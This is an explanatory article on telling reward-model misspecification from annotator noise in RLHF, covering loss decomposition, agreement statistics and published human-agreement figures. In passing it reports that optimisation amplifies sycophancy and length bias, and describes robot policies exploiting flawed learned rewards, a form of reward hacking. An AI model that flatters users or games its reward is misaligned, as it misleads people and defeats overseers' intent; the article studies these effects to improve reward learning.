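# Telling Reward-Model Misspecification from Annotator Noise When Human Agreement Is Low

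## What do "noise" and "misspecification" mean for a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI systems, mostly chatbots, on people's judgements of their answers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect people's votes on which of two responses is better and use them to fit another model, the reward model, which can score any response. Third, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The reward model replaces human judges in the third step because that step involves far more responses than people could read.

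People often disagree about which of two responses is better, so no reward model predicts every vote. Some of the votes it gets wrong are random noise, such as slips, guesses, or arbitrary choices between two answers of similar quality. Others may follow a pattern that the model cannot represent, a problem statisticians call misspecification. The two are hard to tell apart because both appear in the data as votes that went against the prediction.

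### From votes to scores

Each data point is a comparison in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses, then picks the better response. Most annotators are paid workers whom developers hire through vendors. In many interfaces, annotators also rate how strong their preference is. Lambert describes early work in which annotators used an eight-point scale, from "A is far better" to "B is far better", but developers reduced each rating to a vote for A or B before training.

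Researchers may filter and combine annotators' votes before training a reward model on them. For a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, asked three to five annotators about each comparison. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. The annotators chose among six grades of preference or marked neither response as valid, and a single "neither" removed the comparison. For each remaining comparison, the researchers kept the three votes closest to one another, discarded the comparison if those votes were more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged and rounded them into a single score. They kept ties in the published data but did not train the reward models on them.

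Other datasets have only one vote per comparison from the start. The experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025) use a dataset with four votes on each comparison and keep one at random to imitate typical RLHF data. They also drop ties, which make up 26 percent of the votes. So a developer who wants to study disagreement may find that an earlier step deleted it or that nobody recorded it.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number, the score $r(x,y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model links scores to votes. It assumes that the log-odds of preferring one response equal the difference between the two scores:

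$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A score gap of 0 predicts an even split of votes, a gap of 1 predicts that 73 percent of votes go to the higher-scored response, and a gap of 2 predicts 88 percent. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction because the predictions depend only on the gaps.

Training picks the scores that make the observed votes most probable. For a vote in which the annotator chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the loss is

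$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

which amounts, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, to logistic regression on score differences. With a gap of 1, a vote for the higher-scored response costs 0.31 and a vote against it costs 1.31. Now suppose that 73 of every 100 annotators really do prefer the first response. The average loss is then lowest at a gap of about 1, and at that gap it is still 0.58. A reward model that is exactly right about this population mispredicts 27 votes in every 100.

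### Three parts of the error

Call the fraction of a stated annotator population that would pick the first response the vote share, $p$, and call the model's predicted probability $q$. The expected loss on that comparison splits in two:

$$-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q) \;=\; H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q).$$

$H(p)$, the entropy of the vote, is 0.58 in the example and does not depend on the model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction is from the vote share and is zero only when the two are equal. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the overall Bradley–Terry training objective is a constant plus the average divergence between true and predicted vote shares.

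The divergence has two possible causes, and separating them takes three predictors. Let $f^*$ be the best possible predictor given the inputs, $h^*$ the best one that the chosen type of model can express, and $\hat h$ the one that training actually produced. Writing $L$ for expected loss,

$$L(\hat h) = \underbrace{L(f^*)}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{L(h^*) - L(f^*)}_{\text{misspecification}} + \underbrace{L(\hat h) - L(h^*)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

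*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same division under the names aleatoric, model and approximation uncertainty. More data or better training reduces estimation error, but fixing misspecification requires a different type of model, one that can express $f^*$. *DEUP* (2021) formally defines a learner as misspecified when $f^*$ lies outside the set of functions it can represent.

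Pukdee and colleagues show the difference in a simulation. They built one set of vote shares that fits the Bradley–Terry formula and another that doesn't, then trained the same small network on growing samples from each. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in predicted vote share fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the first set and from 10.2 to 6.6 on the second. The gap between the two error curves stayed at three to four points throughout. The researchers knew the true vote shares because they had invented them, but nobody knows the true shares behind human votes. On its own, the second curve would look like that of a model learning normally from noisy data.

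Large irreducible error also makes the other two parts hard to see. If the irreducible error is 0.58, models with losses of 0.60 and 0.62 look almost equally good, though the second loss is twice as far above 0.58. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) gives this as the reason for estimating the noise level before comparing methods.

Annotator noise here means variation in votes that no recorded or recordable feature predicts. This definition depends on whether the variation is predictable, whatever its cause, and so differs from some common usage. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) defines noise as unwanted variation that hides an item's true label, with examples that include lapses of attention and unclear guidelines. But an unclear guideline can push many annotators the same way, and a model could learn to predict that. Similarly, the effects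 of fatigue look random in a table of votes alone, but perhaps less so once the table includes hours worked.

### Four kinds of misspecification

A reward model may fail to represent a feature of the response that affects annotators' votes. Wang and colleagues let their annotators check factual claims by internet search. If annotators mark down false claims, and the reward model's internal representation of a text does not distinguish a false date from a correct one, then no setting of the final layer will reproduce those votes. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) isolates this effect in a simulation that draws votes from a true Bradley–Terry model and fits the scores on distorted copies of the features. More comparisons reduced the statistical error but not the error caused by the distortion.

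Hidden context is a different gap, in which something outside the prompt and the responses affects the votes but is not given to the model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define the term in *Distributional Preference Learning* and give the example of a college-admissions chatbot that learns from its users' votes. Low-income students want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students like them, and high-income students would rather read something else. If 80 percent of users are high-income and everyone votes by interest, the reward model learns to score responses that mention the grant about 1.4 lower, and the low-income students' votes look just like a careless annotator's mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues point to the same structure in a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, where annotators judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others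 by harmlessness. When one model is trained on the pooled data, its input doesn't include which criterion applied.

The formula that links scores to choices can also be wrong, even if the model has every relevant input. For example, people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No three scores can reproduce this cycle, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces to people judging different comparisons by different attributes.

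Finally, the votes may measure something other than what the developer wanted. Annotators may favour a longer response because it appears more helpful, or reward confidence when the answer is wrong, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. The formal definition fits this case poorly, because if annotators consistently reward confidence, a reward model can match every vote share and have no misspecification in the sense of $L(h^*) - L(f^*)$. The gap is between the votes and the developer's goal, so comparing predictions with votes won't reveal it. Finding it requires outside evidence, such as a check on which answers were correct.

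Whether a vote belongs in this last category depends on what the developer asked for. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) asked 3,603 annotators in five countries to follow their own opinion rather than an external rubric. Wang and colleagues gave their annotators guidelines, which for multilingual data included penalising a response in the wrong language. A vote based purely on personal taste therefore follows the first project's instructions but deviates from the second's. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

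### Irreducible with which inputs?

The irreducible loss $L(f^*)$ depends on the model's inputs as well as on the people voting. Suppose half of all readers like long answers and half like short ones, and each reader votes by taste 90 percent of the time and the other way by mistake 10 percent of the time. If they compare a long and a short answer of equal quality, the vote splits evenly, so a model that receives only the text can achieve at most 50 percent accuracy, and its irreducible loss is 0.69. If the model also receives the reader's taste, the best accuracy rises to 90 percent and the irreducible loss drops to 0.33, even though the readers vote as before. The missing input therefore accounts for four fifths of the errors that a text-only model must treat as chance (40 of every 50).

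This is why hidden context can count as either irreducible error or misspecification. If the stated input is the text, the equation above counts the error from hidden context as irreducible, because even $f^*$ depends only on the text. Relative to everything the developer could have recorded, the same error is misspecification. Both descriptions are correct, so calling an error irreducible means little without specifying the inputs.

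*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to human choices. It uses 8,906 answers from 179 students, who stated the lowest sure payment they would accept in place of each of 50 lotteries. Guessing each lottery's average payout gave a mean squared error of 103.8, and Cumulative Prospect Theory, a standard model of choice under risk, reduced it to 67.4. Because each lottery had so many answers, the researchers could estimate the lowest achievable error directly by predicting the average answer to each lottery. That error was 65.6, so the theory had achieved 95 percent of the reduction in error possible from the prizes and odds alone. A better formula using the same inputs could improve predictions very little, and the researchers concluded that real progress would need new inputs, such as a grouping of the students by their answers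 to other lotteries.

Their method needs many answers to the same question. A reward-model dataset with one vote on each of 40,000 different comparisons has no repeated votes to average, which is a large part of why the problem is harder for reward models than for lotteries.

Machine-learning researchers disagree about what counts as "irreducible" error. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, illustrate the disagreement with a straight line fitted to curved data. One camp calls the error left by the best straight line irreducible because more data will not remove it. The other calls it reducible because a curve would remove it. Under the first usage, misspecification counts as noise by definition, so only the second usage allows us to distinguish the two. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that practitioners who follow the first usage may pass up better models or additional sources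 of data.

Whether more data helps can depend on the kind of data a developer collects. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case where all the training examples come from a region in which labels are coin flips, while a single hidden bit fixes the labels in another region. A million more examples from the first region would provide no information about that bit, but one example from the second would reveal it. Young therefore separates uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from uncertainty that only data from a different source would remove. The long-and-short example is similar. Another million anonymous single votes would leave the text-only model at 50 percent, while a modest number of votes with reader identities attached would reveal the two tastes.

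### Two measures of agreement

Nobody observes vote shares directly, so people usually start from inter-annotator agreement, which is how often two annotators give the same vote on the same comparison. If two annotators match on 65 of 100 comparisons, their percentage agreement is 65 percent.

Two people who vote at random will also match quite often, and chance-corrected measures try to allow for that. The most common is Cohen's kappa,

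$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement to expect if each annotator kept their own overall voting rates but voted independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative below it.

Everything hangs on $P_e$. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, work through a series of small examples, three of which look like this when recast as 100 comparisons between a response A and a response B:

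| Votes | Both pick A | They differ | Both pick B | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 40 | 15 | 45 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Mostly A | 80 | 15 | 5 | 85% | 78% | 0.32 |
| Nearly all A | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

When nearly every vote goes to A, two annotators would agree about 90 percent of the time without looking at the responses, so 90 percent agreement is no better than chance. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, raters gave exactly the same rating 78.6 percent of the time on one quality, but kappa was −0.11 because almost all the ratings fell into one category.

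Comparisons between responses mostly avoid this problem. If the order of the two responses is random, each position wins about half the votes, so chance agreement $P_e$ is close to 0.5 and kappa is roughly twice the agreement minus one. An agreement of 65 percent then becomes a kappa of 0.30, which looks far worse but carries the same information. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a dataset with 80 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.59 as an example of what happens when one category dominates, but those figures imply a chance agreement of 51 percent, about what two evenly used categories would give. The problem does return if, for example, the stronger model's response is always in position A.

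Kraus and Kroll recommend chance-corrected scores over percentage agreement. Others doubt that kappa corrects for chance. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* relays the objection that kappa wrongly treats annotators as if they were always guessing. Percentage agreement has the advantage of being in the same units as a reward model's accuracy. Both measures also depend on what the collectors did to the data before calculating them. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89, but they used a weighted version that penalizes small differences less, and they first removed outlying votes and the most contested comparisons.

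Neither measure shows whether disagreement has a pattern. In the earlier example of readers with fixed tastes for long or short answers, two readers drawn at random share a taste half the time and then agree on 82 percent of comparisons. Otherwise they agree on 18 percent. Overall agreement is 50 percent and kappa is 0. Annotators who tossed coins would produce the same two numbers. Yet a model given each reader's taste could predict 90 percent of the readers' votes, while no model could beat 50 percent on the coin tosses.

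## Why does it matter whether the unexplained votes are noise?

Suppose a reward model mispredicts a third of the votes. If those votes are random, the scores probably still rank responses correctly, and more votes will make them more precise. If the votes follow a pattern that the model missed, more votes of the same kind will only make the wrong scores more precise, and a language model trained to raise those scores may shift towards responses that the reward model overrates.

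### Random flips and one-sided errors

Let every vote flip with the same probability $e$, whoever cast it and whatever the responses were. A recorded vote for the first response then comes either from someone who prefers it and did not slip, or from someone who prefers the other and did:

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e.$$

If the true vote share $p$ is 70 percent and the flip rate $e$ is 20 percent, the recorded share $p'$ is 62 percent. In general, $p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$, so flips shrink every lead by the same factor and leave an even split even. The winner stays the same as long as fewer than half the votes flip.

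A reward model that fits the flipped votes learns a score gap of 0.49 for this comparison, where the clean votes would have given 0.85. When Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) deliberately flipped labels in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, predictions likewise moved towards 50 percent and mostly did not reverse. The flips also increase the amount of data needed, because establishing a 62 percent majority with a given confidence takes about three times as many votes as establishing a 70 percent one.

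Errors that depend on the response can reverse the ranking. Suppose 55 of 100 annotators would, on a careful reading, prefer a short correct answer to a long one that contains a mistake. One in five of those 55 skims, takes length for thoroughness and votes for the long answer, while nobody errs in the other direction. The short answer then loses with 44 votes, even though only 11 votes in 100 changed, compared with 20 in 100 in the random case. Collecting more votes would not fix this, because the short answer's share would stay near 44 percent.

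A blind spot in the model, such as the false dates mentioned earlier, does similar damage even when the votes are sound.

### What optimisation does to a small error

The third step of RLHF makes one-sided errors worse, because it searches for responses with high scores. A common version of that step penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$. Its ideal solution is

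$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{k\, r(x,y)},$$

where a larger $k$ means stronger optimisation. Suppose that half of the starting model's responses agree with a user's mistaken belief, and that agreeing adds 0.2 to the score while nothing else differs. A gap of 0.2 corresponds to a vote share of 55 percent, which few people would notice in a table of votes. At $k = 10$, however, the share of agreeing responses rises from 50 to 88 percent. Random flips cannot create such a gap where none exists, since they leave an even split even.

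*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this mechanism for sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user already believes. The analysis assumes a reward model with infinite data and exact optimisation, so the amplification cannot come from estimation error. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), whether a trait grows or shrinks depends on how endorsing the user's view covaries with earning a high score across the starting model's responses. The fault is in what annotators reward, which is the gap between votes and goal described earlier.

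Length is the best-known practical case. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that RLHF turns a slight preference for longer responses in the data into a large one in the trained model. But two methods that removed the effect of length from the reward model lowered overall accuracy. They also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators found a longer answer useful, so length was partly a real reason for the votes and not only a distraction.

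### Accurate reward models that produced bad behaviour

Even a reward model with very high accuracy may have these problems. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested whether high accuracy is enough, using simulated robots. They wrote a true reward for each task, used it to generate votes on pairs of robot movements, and trained small neural networks on 52,326 comparisons. They then trained one robot policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

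| Task | Accuracy on held-out votes | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing policy a higher score than the successful one, so weak policy training does not explain the failures. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the spinning arm's joints moved far faster than in any of the comparisons. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements approached the patient's face from the front, where the signed distance between spoon and mouth predicted votes almost as well as the absolute distance. The learned reward therefore favoured moving the spoon behind the patient's head.

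By the definition used here, this is mostly not misspecification in the runs above. The networks had the inputs they needed, and Tien and colleagues took the high accuracy on new comparisons as evidence of enough data and capacity. The problem arises because expected loss is an average over the comparisons in the dataset, while optimisation moves to responses that the dataset barely covers. Two reward functions can have nearly the same expected loss and still score those responses very differently.

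In another experiment, the researchers did remove an input, hiding the food from the feeding task's reward model. The robot's success rate fell from 97 to 4 percent, and it spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without seeing the food, so the reward model needed that information to learn what people wanted, but the policy didn't need it to do the task.

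Random flips preserve the ranking in vote shares and when data is ample, but with limited data, noise can make it harder to rule out a wrong explanation. In the same experiments, Tien and colleagues tried several kinds of imperfect voter, including one who reversed 10 percent of votes at random, and found that noise made the policies much worse while test accuracy stayed high. A likely reason is that only a few comparisons separate the true cause from a feature that merely accompanies it, and noise obscures those first.

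These were small networks on toy tasks, and the votes came from a formula. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, found a milder version of the problem in language reward models. They took responses already rated for truthfulness and instruction-following, and computed votes from a rule that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They varied how strongly the two ratings were correlated in the training data, and tested each model on similar data and on data where the correlation was negative.

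As the training correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on similar data fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 percent, while accuracy on the reversed data fell from 64.5 to 57.8 percent. At a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 found in the full dataset, the accuracies were 67.8 and 59.7 percent. The two accuracies already differed at zero correlation, so part of the gap must have another cause. A developer who measured accuracy only on similar data would have seen almost no sign of the growing weakness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe it as a statistical problem that enough data could in principle solve, since the informative combinations were rare but not absent.

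Their second experiment uses the Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness data described earlier, but also gives the reward model the criterion that applied. In the original data, the criterion always matches the type of prompt. Models trained on such data did well on matching examples but scored just under 55 percent when applying one criterion to the other's prompts. Accuracy improved once the training data included mismatched examples. Recording hidden context is therefore of limited use if the context never varies independently of the text.

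*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) examines the effect on a trained language model by comparing reward-model scores in mathematics with the share of final answers that are correct. As training against standard reward models proceeded, accuracy fell to varying degrees and the gap between score and accuracy widened. A reward model designed to ignore irrelevant features did better, but it raised final-answer accuracy by only 1 to 1.5 percent.

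### How much one vote should count

The harm described so far comes from a wrong score. A second harm arises when a learner also estimates how reliable people are, because votes it cannot explain make people look unreliable.

The usual way to express reliability is a rationality coefficient, $\beta$, inside the choice formula:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]\big).$$

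At $\beta = 0$ people choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they pick the higher-scored response more consistently. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods fix one value of $\beta$ for all feedback. Doubling $\beta$ and halving every score changes no prediction, so an ordinary reward model absorbs $\beta$ into the scale of its scores. A learner can estimate $\beta$ separately only if something else fixes that scale.

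To see what the estimate does, take a learner that is choosing between two hypotheses, such as "people want short answers here" and "people want long answers here". If it believes that votes match the true hypothesis with probability $a$, each vote shifts the log-odds between the two by

$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

Each vote carries 2.20 units of evidence at $a = 0.9$ and 0.41 at $a = 0.6$. Suppose the learner starts with odds of 80 to 1 in favour of the wrong hypothesis. If it treats votes as 90 percent reliable, two votes for the right hypothesis are enough to reverse the odds, but at 60 percent it needs eleven. The weights differ by a factor of 5.4, which also applies when the later votes are mixed, because every vote carries the same reduced weight.

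The learner's best available hypothesis may match only 60 percent of the annotators' votes because the annotators are careless, or because they are 90 percent consistent about something the learner cannot represent, such as whether the dates are right. If the learner attributes the other 40 percent to unreliability, it will also give less weight to those annotators when they object to something it *can* represent.

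A standard reward model doesn't do this automatically, because it doesn't estimate annotators' reliability. But developers can produce the same result by hand if they drop annotators who often disagree with the model or filter out comparisons it gets wrong.

### Estimating reliability from the fit

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turned this ambiguity into a warning signal. Their robot learns how to carry a cup from people who guide or push its arm. It represents a person's aim as a set of weights $\theta$ on a few features of the movement $\mathbf{x}$, collected in $\Phi(\mathbf{x})$, and assumes that people tend to choose movements of low cost:

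$$P(\mathbf{x} \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{-\beta\,\theta^{\top}\Phi(\mathbf{x})}.$$

Earlier methods fixed $\beta$, but this one keeps a joint probability distribution over $\theta$ and $\beta$. It holds $\theta$ at unit length so that a change in the scale of $\theta$ cannot offset a change in $\beta$. If some set of weights explains the movement well, the distribution concentrates on those weights and a high $\beta$. If none does, it spreads over all the weights at low values of $\beta$, and the robot can stop and ask, discard the input, or continue with the updated distribution. Continuing has much the same effect as discarding the input, because at $\beta = 0$ every $\theta$ makes the movement equally likely and the belief about $\theta$ does not change.

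Twelve people showed a robot how to move a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's three features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When participants tried to avoid the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations led to the right weights with high confidence. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, confidence was low for every set of weights. The researchers had predicted both results.

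The laptop case also shows how doubt about some demonstrations reduces trust in the rest. Two participants came too close to the laptop. The combined analysis of all twelve demonstrations gave a most probable $\beta$ of about 1, whereas a single good demonstration had given 100.

Two other cases went less well. In one, which used a different starting position, some of the movements that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, and the algorithm inferred from these with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. In the other, people tried to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot did have a feature for this. But they lowered the cup gradually, while the robot's formula called for lowering it to table height immediately, so one natural demonstration looked like a poor attempt. All twelve demonstrations together still pointed to the right feature.

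The robot had to estimate $\beta$ within moments of a physical correction, so the researchers used an approximation. They compared the force of a person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the features in the robot's model by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than that, they were probably trying to correct a feature missing from the model. In recordings from another twelve people, the estimates of $\beta$ were significantly higher when the model included the feature the person was correcting.

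A final study, also with twelve participants, compared estimating $\beta$ with keeping it fixed. Participants corrected either the cup's height or its angle, and the robot's model included the relevant feature in half of the tasks. In those tasks, the two methods ended about equally close to the desired movement. When the feature was missing, the fixed method adjusted the wrong features, and estimating $\beta$ gave a significantly better result. Participants also reported less unintended learning. The robot never learned the missing feature, so estimating $\beta$ only kept it from learning the wrong things from the pushes.

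Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their robot may explain a person's input fairly well even when the person wants something outside its hypotheses, "thus confusing misspecification for slight noise". They expect this more often with expressive models, where some hypothesis fits almost any single input, and the only remedy they see is more data and more varied data. Their robot chose among 19 sets of weights on three features. A language reward model is far more expressive, so the warning applies to it more strongly.

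They add that a low $\beta$ does not show whether the robot lacks a feature or has the wrong model of how people choose, as the table demonstrations suggest. In general, choices alone cannot determine both what people value and how they err. A low $\beta$ also does not rule out carelessness. Ignoring the input limits the immediate damage in each case, but the robot needs a new feature only if one is missing.

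### Detecting a missing feature from early orders

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a test that can, under some conditions, distinguish misspecification from noise. In their simulations, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of ten actions, usually choosing a good one but sometimes making a mistake. The robot uses these orders to estimate how much the person cares about each feature of the actions. It then takes the action that is best according to that estimate, even if that means disobeying.

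With the right features, this robot earns more reward for the person than one that always obeys. If features are missing, it disobeys too often and can do worse than an obedient robot. Irrelevant extra features are much less harmful. They make the robot more obedient, but it still eventually outperforms one that always obeys.

The test is whether a robot that had seen only one order would choose to carry it out. If the robot picks the weights under which that order was most probable, it will obey whenever *any* weights would make the ordered action the best one. With enough features, almost every action is best under some weights, so even a careless order passes. If many orders fail, the robot probably lacks the features that the person is using. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey the first ten orders regardless and run this test on each. If too few passed, the robot kept obeying. This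 robot did better than the original when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

Developers want to distinguish carelessness from a missing feature, but the test works poorly for reward models. Some setting of the scores will fit any single vote between two responses, unless the model represents the two identically internally. Contradictions appear only across many votes, where random error also produces them.

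Milli and colleagues also show that a wrong estimate of reliability can change a robot's actions only if the robot combines the orders with prior beliefs. The assumed reliability then determines how far the orders outweigh those beliefs. If the robot relies on the orders alone, changing the assumed reliability rescales all the weights together, so its actions stay the same. In the earlier example of the eleven votes, discounting likewise did harm because the votes had to overcome the learner's prior belief.

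### When discounting is right

If annotators really are right only 60 percent of the time, discounting their votes to 0.41 units each is correct. After three votes for the same option, a learner that used 2.20 would hold odds of 729 to 1, when the evidence supports about 3.4 to 1. Milli and colleagues prove that, unless the person giving orders is perfectly rational, a robot with the right model will do better by treating the orders as fallible evidence than by following them literally. The more often the person errs, the more the robot eventually gains, although it learns more slowly.

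*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* therefore proposes setting $\beta$ for each judgement according to how reliable that judgement is expected to be, so that doubtful votes count for less. This is reasonable unless reliability is estimated from the model's failure to predict the vote, which would make the reasoning circular in the way described above.

The same person can also be more reliable about some features than others. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, assume that someone teaching a robot attends well to some features and hardly at all to others. Their method keeps what it learned about the features the person attended to and discards what it inferred about the rest. It then asks the person to compare movements that differ in the neglected features, and can tell them which features to look at. In simulation, discarding the doubtful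 inferences improved the result by 13 percent on average after five questions, compared with a standard method. In a study with twelve people, discarding those inferences and telling people which features to look at both helped, but the researchers told the system which feature the earlier teaching had neglected. If the system had to identify that feature itself, its mistakes would carry over into the questions.

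*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) treats votes that contradict a hand-written reward as the most useful part of the data. Its method starts from that reward and learns a correction to it from votes. A penalty discourages any change where the votes agree with the original reward, and where they disagree, the method is biased towards lowering the score of the rejected behaviour. On a set of tasks where optimising the original reward led to bad behaviour, the method matched or beat the alternatives, usually with far fewer votes than learning a reward from scratch.

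The simulated voters in those tests followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so some of their contradictions were due to chance, and the method still worked. But it cannot identify a chance contradiction from a single vote. Only further votes on similar behaviour can show whether the original reward was wrong.

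## How low is human agreement, and what accuracy does it allow?

A reward model that correctly predicts 70 percent of votes may be nearly perfect or quite poor, depending on how predictable the votes are. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that 55 percent accuracy would be a striking success in predicting stock prices but a failure in predicting the movement of the planets. Reward models are usually judged against inter-annotator agreement. The highest accuracy a model can reach is at least equal to that agreement and may be up to 12.5 percentage points higher, although some researchers treat the two as the same.

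### Published figures

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), paid labelers chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. Labelers agreed with each other on 72 percent of the training comparisons. On a subset that the researchers also judged, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. The standard errors are two and four points respectively, so the difference may be chance. These figures exclude votes of indifference. Agreement ranged from about 65 percent for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85 percent for the best labelers on the easiest. When researchers discussed comparisons, they agreed about 95 percent of the time.

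*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports 72.6 percent agreement among the labelers who supplied its training data and 77.3 percent among a separate group. Labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. In a test of generalization to new labelers, reward models predicted the preferences of labelers in their training data with 72.4 percent accuracy and those of other labelers with 69.6 percent accuracy.

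*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63 percent agreement on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, measured between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers rather than among the crowdworkers. The dataset has no ties and omits comparisons on which the worker chose the weakest grade of preference. The researchers did not remove workers for disagreeing with them. Agreement also depends on the question asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 61.65 percent of comparisons when giving one overall preference, 69 percent when judging helpfulness alone and 66.53 percent when judging safety alone.

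More recent figures cover a similar range. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had three doctoral students judge 300 pairs of chatbot answers in Chinese, with a tie as a third option. Any two students agreed on 76.7 to 80 percent of the pairs. Jin and colleagues report that agreement in earlier work usually ranged from 60 to 75 percent. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts voted on each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4 percent of the time, and kappa ranged from 0.35 for reports on the arts to 0.50 for law and regulation.

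*IsoVRBench* (2026) reports only 59.4 percent human agreement over three rounds of votes on 240 pairs of AI-generated videos. But on other pairs, where one video had a deliberately introduced weakness, people gave the expected answer 84 to 100 percent of the time. On two of those weaknesses, both involving reused frames, people scored 93 and 100 percent while the median reward model scored below 50. Low agreement on one set of videos therefore did not mean that the reward models had learned to detect everything people could see.

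In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two reward models on votes from Arena, a site where the public compares chatbot answers. They kept only pairs with a clear human winner. One model was Arena's own, trained on more than five million human preferences, and the other was the public model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B.

| Type of prompt | Pairs | Arena's model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
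| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other specialist knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

With so few pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of two to four points. Li and colleagues also report 68 to 81 percent agreement on arena comparisons, but this is agreement between their ranking method and reward-model preferences, not accuracy on human votes.

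The next table puts the main figures side by side. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Source | Whose votes | Ties and selection | Agreement | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two labelers, on summaries from one small model | Indifferent votes left out | 68.6% | 70.8% |
| InstructGPT | Two training labelers | Pairs taken from rankings | 72.6% | 72.4% |
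| Anthropic's data | Researcher and crowdworker | No ties, weakest preferences dropped | about 63% | – |
| Jin and colleagues | Two of three students | Tie counted as a third answer | 76.7–80% | 79–84% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Two of three experts | All 5,651 pairs counted | 71.4% | 65.7% |
| *IsoVRBench* | Three rounds of votes | All 240 pairs counted | 59.4% | – |
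| Li and colleagues | Arena's users | Ties left out | – | 71.5–87.5% and 57.3–70.8% |

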